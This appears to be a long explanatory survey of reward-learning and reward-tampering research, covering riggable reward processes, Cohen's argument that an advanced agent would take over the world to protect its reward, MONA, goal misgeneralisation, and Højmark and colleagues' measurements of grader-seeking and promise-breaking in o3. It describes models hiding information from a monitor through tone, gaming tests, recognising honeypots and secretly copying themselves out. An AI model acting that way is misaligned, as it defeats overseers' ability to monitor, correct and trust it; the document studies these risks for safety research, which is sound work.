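Christiano and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons during training, which helped them correct the learned reward. But when an agent's reward depends on people's answers, the agent may gain by influencing those answers. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning process should have to prevent this.

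A reward-learning process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions it might arrive at is the same whatever the agent does. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it.

Suppose a child decides between banking and medicine by asking one parent and adopting the answer as a goal. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the child only discovers what both already think. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

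If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable but influenceable. Either parent says "banker" half the time, so the child's choice of which parent to ask doesn't change the average. But when the parents would give different answers, that choice still decides the career.

Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a small grid world, where an agent gets 10 for reaching some money if its goal is banking and 1 for reaching a stethoscope if its goal is medicine. Each move costs 0.1. The money and the stethoscope are one move away in opposite directions, and the father is closer than the mother. An agent that has asked nobody gives each goal half the weight. The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct one and compared the standard agent with an agent whose reward was always what the mother would have said:

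| Parents' answers | Process | What the standard agent does | True return, standard agent | True return, other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Unriggable, influenceable | Asks the father and obeys | 2.45 | 5.0 |
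| Same answer, decided by a coin toss | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case the agent already knows what the mother will say, but its goal does not become banking until it asks. Asking wastes four moves, so the agent ends up worse off under either goal than if it had gone straight to the money. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss like this. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids asking because the answer would commit it to the smaller prize.

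Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Only a weaker converse holds: if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same average rewards as some uninfluenceable one. The equivalent process may use odd rewards. For example, if independent coin tosses decide the parents' answers, it could give each career half the weight when the parents disagree, and give banking a weight of 1.5 and medicine −0.5 when both say "banker". After one parent says "banker", the other is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the average is the banking reward.

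An agent can manipulate even an unriggable reward process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

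Defining the reward by a counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour has a reason to write the note itself. It loses that reason if it is told to maximise what the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. However, the agent then has to work out what would have happened, and the designers can no longer correct its goal in response to what it does. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

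### Would an advanced agent intervene?

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with its reward even if people could measure exactly what they wanted. Cohen explains their main example in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that shows how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

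Given everything the agent has seen, its reward could be either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test these explanations by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the first explanation, the one the designers wanted the agent to believe. If the agent plans far ahead, its best strategy is to show the camera a 1 and stop anyone from ever removing it.

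Cohen, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, restates the six premises and discusses where each might fail:

| Premise about a sufficiently advanced agent | An agent for which it may fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | One that wins at chess without any idea that rewards exist |
| It plans rationally and understands the value of information | A pessimistic agent, or one trained to stay close to human behaviour |
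| It has no strong bias against the "camera" explanation | One that has only ever seen chessboards |
| It can test the two explanations cheaply | One that plans only briefly ahead, or no longer sees its reward |
| It can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out | One sealed in a room with its operator |
| It can probably beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible | One of merely human ability |

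The premise about forming hypotheses has attracted the most criticism. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about policy gradient methods, disputes that training produces an agent that seeks reward. An agent could earn plenty of reward by pursuing something else, such as winning at chess. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out what earns reward in each game and then pursue it. Critics answer that people do this using prior ideas of what counts as success. Cohen responds that if reward measures success, looking for the source of success amounts to looking for the source of reward.

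This reply works best for an agent that keeps receiving rewards and learning from them, and most deployed language models do neither. Cohen accepts that an agent that no longer sees its reward cannot run the test with the paper. He suggests that such an agent would act on both explanations, protecting a 1 in front of the camera and also improving the number on the box.

Cohen concedes that a chess program would probably never consider the "camera" explanation, because "the world is a chessboard" is far simpler than a description of a planet containing a computer that simulates chess. But an agent that does useful work in the world needs to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the camera explanation adds little complexity. Marking some rewards as invalid during training would not rule it out. If people blocked the camera and pressed a button to say that those rewards did not count,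 the agent could conclude that its reward was whatever the camera saw when nobody pressed the button.

Even if the test is easy to run, keeping control of the reward would be hard. Cohen says in the interview that the agent "would really have to take over the world", because people would switch it off if it tried anything smaller. The interviewer suggests that editing its own memory would be easier. Cohen answers that someone could still shut it down the next day, so an agent that plans far ahead would seek control anyway.

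Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step for doing its job, would receive 1 per step forever if it took control, and would receive 0 forever if it tried and failed. It should try only if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If its job gave 0.95 per step, it would need a chance above 95 per cent. High rewards for doing its job therefore deter an agent that could easily fail, but not one that is almost certain to succeed, which is why the argument needs its last two premises.

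The cheating rates that METR and Gray Swan found support the early premises better than the late ones. Models do sometimes interfere with scoring code they can reach, so it is not far-fetched that a more capable agent would consider where its reward comes from. But in those tests, interfering took little effort and did not require overpowering anyone. Cohen estimates that if human-level AI arrives by 2070, the risk of an existential catastrophe is at least 39 per cent. This estimate comes from adding up deliberately optimistic probabilities for every route to survival. These probabilities are Cohen's judgements, and someone who doubts that an agent could take control will get a much lower figure.

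### Approval before the outcome

Cohen sees little benefit in having a person check each action for danger, because an agent planning to seize control would already have to avoid looking suspicious. Limiting how far ahead the agent is trained to plan is more promising. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", combines this limit with advice from an overseer who can look further ahead.

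ordinary training maximises: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA maximises: reward now + approval now

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made before the consequences are known. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

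The researchers tested MONA in a grid world where an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera ends the attempt when it sees a box go in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both in. The reward for the second box offsets the penalty for 100 steps, so a short detour to block the camera increases the agent's total reward. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but they could still do so at some planning horizon without blocking the camera.

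A second test used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to assess invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

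With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, while its average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to pass on the nationality through its tone. For a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it reported a very low debt-to-income ratio if she was Welsh and very little disposable income, as a warning, if she was English. Changing only the nationality sharply reduced the ordinary model's performance but not that of the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without that information.

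This does not show that the monitor taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used tone. They suspect the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

In a third experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made a poor program look good. The MONA model earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. This was not a realistic training run, because the researchers had told the model to start out as a bad programmer. Without that instruction, it was too good for training to improve it much.

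MONA fails if the approval depends on what happens after the action. In one version of the loan test, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each rewritten application, and the approval was based on how that decision scored. The model soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its rewrites. The approval therefore has to be what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, which has the disadvantage that an overseer may discourage good actions without recognising their value. For example, AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to experts, so an overseer would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

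The method also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. For example, a model that can see the tests may write a program that only lists the expected answers. Designers can make each step longer to include more of the plan, but then the overseer has more to check at once.

### Feedback that the action cannot change

Another approach is to ask the overseer about a different action from the one the agent has just taken. Farquhar and colleagues say that a 2020 version by Uesato and colleagues, called decoupled approval, needs stronger assumptions than MONA.

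Suppose a robot is equally likely to clean a room or to tamper with the tablet its overseer uses to rate actions. The overseer rates cleaning 0.8 and tampering 0, but after the robot tampers, the tablet shows 1 whichever action the robot asks about. If the robot always asks about the action it has just taken, tampering earns 1 and cleaning earns 0.8, so training favours tampering. Suppose instead that the robot picks the action to ask about independently of what it did, with the same equal odds, and the rating is credited to the action asked about. Cleaning then averages 0.9 and tampering 0.5, so training favours cleaning.

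This works because the tampered tablet raises the score of every action. If it showed 1 for tampering and 0 for cleaning, tampering would average 0.5 and cleaning 0.4, and training would favour tampering again.

A designer can also compute the reward somewhere the agent cannot reach, for example by running hidden tests on a separate computer. Cohen designed a stricter arrangement for agents that answer a person's questions. The agent and its operator stay in a sealed room throughout each attempt, and anything that threatens the seal ends the attempt. The agent maximizes only the reward within that attempt, so it gains nothing from influencing the outside world. But the operator has to judge the agent's advice without leaving the room to see whether it works.

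## What a trained system learns from its reward

Cohen's sealed room protects the reward during each attempt. After training, the agent acts on whatever it has learned, which may not be the intended goal. The corridor robot, for example, may have learned to walk right instead of to find the dock.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues produced this failure in a real learner in 2022, using a video game called CoinRun. In training, the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin moved to the left, the agent carried on to the right-hand end, as Ringer (2022) describes in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*. The agent could still find its way through a level, but it showed goal misgeneralisation, which means learning a goal that matched the reward in training but departs from it in new situations.

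This problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compares the CoinRun agent with a classifier that was meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. In both cases, two rules gave the same results on the training data, and the system learned the wrong one.

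When two behaviours earn the same reward, the learner's starting tendencies can decide between them. A simple equation borrowed from population genetics shows how. In each round of training, the logarithm of the ratio between two behaviours changes by

k × (difference in their average rewards)

where k is a learning constant. Suppose an untrained agent is nine times as likely to head right as to head for the coin, and k is 0.1. If the coin is always on the right, both behaviours earn 1 and the ratio stays at nine to one however long training lasts. If the coin is somewhere else in some levels, and an agent that heads right misses it there, the coin-seeking behaviour catches up:

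| Levels with the coin elsewhere | Rounds until the two behaviours are equally common |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| 2% | About 1,100 |
| 10% | About 220 |
| 50% | About 44 |

Real networks are more complicated, because one update can strengthen both behaviours. But *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that an equation of this type predicts quite a lot about language models. The equation combines how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning with how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. With the learning constant fitted on a single run, it predicted the gains in each component of the reward across 318 runs, and the predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. Measurements taken before training also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

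A learner's starting tendencies depend partly on which features it picks up most easily. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of one or more tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drove how the agents generalised.

### Reward as a training signal

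Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* is about whether a trained agent will come to want reward itself. Turner's test is a choice between getting the reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting the reward. An agent that reliably picks the reward is a "reward optimizer", and Turner expects that most trained agents won't be reward optimizers.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to that action, such as recognising a crisp packet and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button produces the reward. Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, because thoughts about the button didn't contribute to its earlier successes and so were never strengthened. A robot that cares about tidying has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing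 it would train the robot to care about buttons instead.

Ringer makes a similar point from the order of events. In the simplest policy gradient training, a separate program computes the rewards after the model has finished acting, so the model never observes them. Ringer compares this to breeding from the dogs that sit on command without ever giving any dog a biscuit. The comparison is helpful but slightly too strong, because breeding selects among many dogs, whereas training repeatedly adjusts one network and can produce only networks that a series of small adjustments leads to.

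Turner also argues that reward should not be understood as a statement of how good each outcome is. This is compatible with the Markov Reward Theorem, which concerns whether a reward can represent a goal, because Turner's claim is about how training on that reward affects a network. A reward that represents the goal perfectly may still produce an agent that heads for the right-hand wall.

The essay goes too far when it advises people to stop worrying about finding rewards that are safe to maximise, because a faulty reward can cause harm even if the agent doesn't want reward. The *CoastRunners* boat had no concept of reward, yet training on a bad score still taught it to circle the lagoon.

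### Agents that might seek reward anyway

A note added to Turner's essay in 2023 limits its argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning to predict what its actions will do. Other agents are designed to pursue reward by searching possible futures for the one with the highest predicted reward. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent, works this way, but doubts that any real system is becoming more like it. Many practical planners search for high scores from a learned value function, which can be wrong in new situations.

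Language models pose a different difficulty because they are trained on text about reinforcement learning before they receive their first reward. When given a programming task, a model may already reason about what the tests will check. If that reasoning leads to a better score, the update strengthens it. Turner's account allows for this, since he says the most direct route to a reward optimizer starts with an agent that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward. His essay does not analyse the effect of pretraining.

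Some current models reason about their graders, the automatic processes that score them. Højmark and colleagues report that two versions of OpenAI's o3 mentioned graders in 30 to 32 per cent of their written reasoning on tests designed to detect this. They also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

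Turner argues that reward-seeking need not emerge just because training selects for high reward and an agent that aims for reward will get plenty. Evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim for it. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. This is a good argument that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but it might still emerge. Turner concedes that if an agent trains on mazes and sonnets, both tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, while thoughts about walls or rhymes are strengthened by only one.

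### Seeking reward and hacking it

Reward-seeking means working out what would be rewarded and acting on it. An agent can do this without cheating, and can cheat without doing this. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination:

| | Uses an unintended route to high reward | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about what earns reward | Fakes the test results after concluding that this will score higher | Considers faking the test results, but expects a grader to catch it |
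| Does not reason about reward | The boat circling the lagoon | Solves the programming task without thinking about the score |

The two models in the right-hand column might submit identical programs. A designer who looked only at their behaviour in training would rate them equally, although one of them would fake the results if its input suggested that nobody was checking.

A system that seeks approval might value it for its own sake, or might want it in order to avoid being retrained and pursue some other aim later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that the second motive needs an extra piece of reasoning, "seek reward only while it serves the long-term plan". If training never includes a case where seeking reward doesn't serve the plan, the system may lose that reasoning and simply seek reward.

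### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tried to separate reward-seekers from models that do what their developers want. One could simply state the grader's preference in the prompt and check whether the model follows it, but models often recognise this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as news articles, academic papers and company memos. Some described a grader that favoured list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, over longer for-loops. The documents did not show any AI model responding to this preference, because the model might have copied the behaviour.

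The effect of teaching a model a single belief was hard to interpret, because a model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and switched to comprehensions.

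To avoid this, the researchers made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader wanted comprehensions and users wanted loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them − rate when users want them

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader and negative if it follows users. A general tendency to use comprehensions raises both rates, so it cancels out. The main results use log-odds instead of plain rates because a rate already near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move.

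Before applying the method to o3, the researchers tested it on three models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it found that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. This result may be accurate, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and the user-pleasing habit was the weakest of the three, so training may not have fully overcome that leaning.

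The main experiment used four versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. For each version, the researchers trained 36 copies, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, whichever party it was paired with. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks, but smaller and less certain on two of the other three main sets.

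Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so the researchers also tried honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it could not finish the task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. These are the rates at which they broke the promise:

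| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. This was close to its rate before it had read any documents, so that belief did not make it dishonest. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it nearly stopped breaking its promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

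This is the best direct evidence so far that reinforcement learning can turn a language model into a reward-seeker. However, it comes from one training run and mostly from coding tasks, and the versions tested were not the finished product. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training with verifiers, but did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning to become a reward-seeker, or the effect may depend on details of how OpenAI trained o3. Comparable tests on other companies' models would help settle this.

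### Why varied training might favour reward-seekers

Moving the coin around during training fixes the CoinRun agent, but more variety may not always help. *Physics of RL*, a post that uses a simplified mathematical model of training, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Suppose a model has 1,000 rounds of training. If every round uses the same task, training can strengthen a task-specific trick 1,000 times. If the rounds are split evenly among 100 unrelated tasks, training can strengthen each such trick only ten times. But predicting what the grader will check is useful in every task, so training can still strengthen that habit 1,000 times.

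In the post's model, each attempt either involves reasoning about reward (reward-seeking) or does not (the direct approach), and the learner gets better at whichever approach it uses more. In a single environment, reward-seeking becomes the dominant approach if it starts with a higher success rate and the direct approach does not improve too quickly, or if reward-seeking improves fast enough to catch up. Adding environments helps reward-seeking as long as reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as direct skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to become dominant.

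The model unrealistically assumes that an agent that reasons about reward gains nothing from getting better at a task directly, and its author advises against taking the details seriously. Working out what the user wants and doing it is also a general habit, as applicable to mazes, sonnets and spreadsheets as reward-seeking is. Task variety should weaken narrow tricks, but that doesn't settle which of these two habits will replace them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to test such arguments with a mathematical framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

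### How learned cheating spreads

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on coding tasks also led to misbehaviour on other kinds of prompt. Højmark and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. A model that cheats may instead have learned only one trick, such as marking every difficult unit test as "skip", without any concept of a grader.

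Their own method somewhat supports this explanation. Redwood Research had trained two open models to hack rewards. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account of the research, notes that this matches Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned the cheating less thoroughly. The documents about coding style had nothing to do with cheating, so the training had taught the models more than particular tricks.

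Anthropic's researchers found that the cheating spread less if the instructions during training said that the shortcut was allowed, a technique known as inoculation prompting. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for a program that skips the hard tests. If the instructions ask for a correct program, the update strengthens the model's tendency both to skip the tests and to ignore what the user asked for. If the instructions say "make the tests pass however you like", the same program follows them, so the same reward doesn't strengthen disobedience.

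Inoculation does not repair the reward, since the model still gets full marks for a program that does not work. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy and cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which inoculation still led to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

### "Do not get caught"

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like learning algorithms might produce advanced AI, thinks that almost every reward in use today would eventually teach a capable system to deceive. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) applies the label "behaviorist" to any reward that depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. That covers game scores, verifiers and reward models alike. The argument runs roughly as follows:

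1. A system learns to follow a rule by sometimes breaking it and losing reward.
2. No overseer notices every violation, so some violations are rewarded.
3. "Follow the rule unless you can get away with breaking it" therefore earns more than "follow the rule".
4. Reinforcement learning tends to produce systems that score highly, so the system ends up with the motive that includes the exception.
5. A system that can plan will apply the exception to large opportunities. Secretly copying itself onto the internet would serve almost any goal, because the copy could gather money and computing power and then help from outside.

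How much an overseer has to notice depends on whether the system can predict what the overseer will miss. Suppose the system gets a reward of 1 for an unnoticed violation and −10 for a noticed one. If the overseer misses 1 per cent of violations at random, the average reward for a violation is −9.89, and training should discourage them all. If the overseer always misses violations in programs above 5,000 lines, a system that cheats only in those programs gets a reward of 1 every time.

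A commenter on Byrnes's post objects that AI overseers need not be perfect, only good enough that the system cannot systematically exploit them. Byrnes replies that his claim is narrower and concerns only what the system would do if it were confident of not being caught. He adds that an overseer can prevent escape without changing the system's wish to escape. The reply is fair, but the third step still depends on mistakes that a learner can recognise. If the mistakes are unpredictable, the system gets no extra reward in training for learning the exception.

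Byrnes also considers honeypots, fake opportunities to misbehave that designers set up to punish any system that takes them. Punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes does not remove the wish to leave, and if a riot leaves the gates open, the prisoner will go. Similarly, a system caught by a honeypot would learn to recognise honeypots. The analogy is partly circular, because a prisoner wants freedom before the first punishment, whereas the punishments partly shape what a system in training wants. It works better if the system has already been rewarded for some violations.

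Another objection is that "follow the rule" is simpler than the same rule with an exception, so training should find it first. Byrnes answers that learners pick up exceptions easily when these help to predict reward. A program that plays *Pac-Man* can learn to avoid ghosts except when they turn blue. Simplicity would favor the rule without the exception if both versions predicted reward equally well, but when violations are rewarded, the version with the exception predicts reward better.

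Byrnes acknowledges that current chatbots don't try to launch coups. The post attributes this to the weak reinforcement learning in RLHF, which mostly makes a pretrained model more polite, and to training that resembles MONA in rewarding short tasks. Byrnes worries more about training with verifiers, because models trained that way already lie and cheat, and longer training could dilute the good habits they learned in pretraining. Byrnes thinks MONA would limit a system's abilities too much to be the answer.

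The broken promises in o3 fit the third and fourth steps quite well, since the late version kept its promises mainly when it believed a grader wanted it to. They provide no evidence for the fifth, because breaking a promise about a file-editing tool takes one action and the experiment did not test whether the model would plan an escape.

As an alternative, Byrnes proposes a reward that depends partly on what the system is thinking, using human social instincts as the example. In Byrnes's account, the brain's reward system responds to signals about a person's thoughts as well as their actions, so someone can feel guilty about a theft that nobody will discover. *Reward Function Design* asks what general principle makes such instincts produce people who are not ruthless, and whether that principle would apply to AI. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argues that more people should work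 on this.

This is more a research programme than a design. Looking inside the system doesn't guarantee an improvement, since curiosity rewards also depend on internal predictions and Byrnes thinks they make matters worse. Byrnes also admits to not having explained in detail how the pessimistic argument fails for rewards that look inside the system. A detector of bad intentions would have blind spots, like any other source of reward, and training against it could favour thoughts that it misreads. The idea is still attractive because the reward could use information that behaviour may not reveal. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represents more hackable and less hackable environments differently, and that suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

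### Situations that separate one goal from another

For the system to learn the intended goal, pursuing that goal must earn more reward than pursuing rival goals in some training situations. The designer of CoinRun can arrange this by moving the coin away from the wall. For a chatbot that might have learned to agree with the user, the designer can include many users who are wrong, provided that the reward source can recognize their mistakes. In both cases, the designer must first think of the rival goal, whether it is reaching the wall or agreeing with the user.

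Seeking reward is a much harder rival to separate from the intended goal. Consider any situation in training and compare a model that does what the designer wants with one that correctly predicts the grader:

| Grader's verdict | What the two models do | Which earns more |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the designer's wishes | The same thing | Neither |
| Departs from the designer's wishes | Different things | The reward-seeker |

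The intended goal has no advantage in either row, and adding more situations only adds cases of the same two kinds. A more accurate grader makes cases in the second row rarer, so training does less to promote reward-seeking, but it cannot give the intended goal the advantage.

Training can still favour a model that pursues the intended goal if the reward-seeker makes mistakes. A grader whose checks are hard to predict will sometimes penalise a model that does only what it expects to be checked. A sufficiently capable reward-seeker would respond by doing the whole task properly whenever it might be graded, and the two models would again earn equal reward. Reasoning about the grader also takes time, so a penalty for long answers might favour the model that works directly on the task.

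Otherwise the outcome depends on what the model was like before the rewards began and on how the training instructions describe the rewarded behaviour. Since the training score cannot distinguish the two models, Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking in versions saved during training, before the model is finished. Their method can distinguish them because it changes the model's beliefs about what the grader wants, which ordinary training leaves the same for both.
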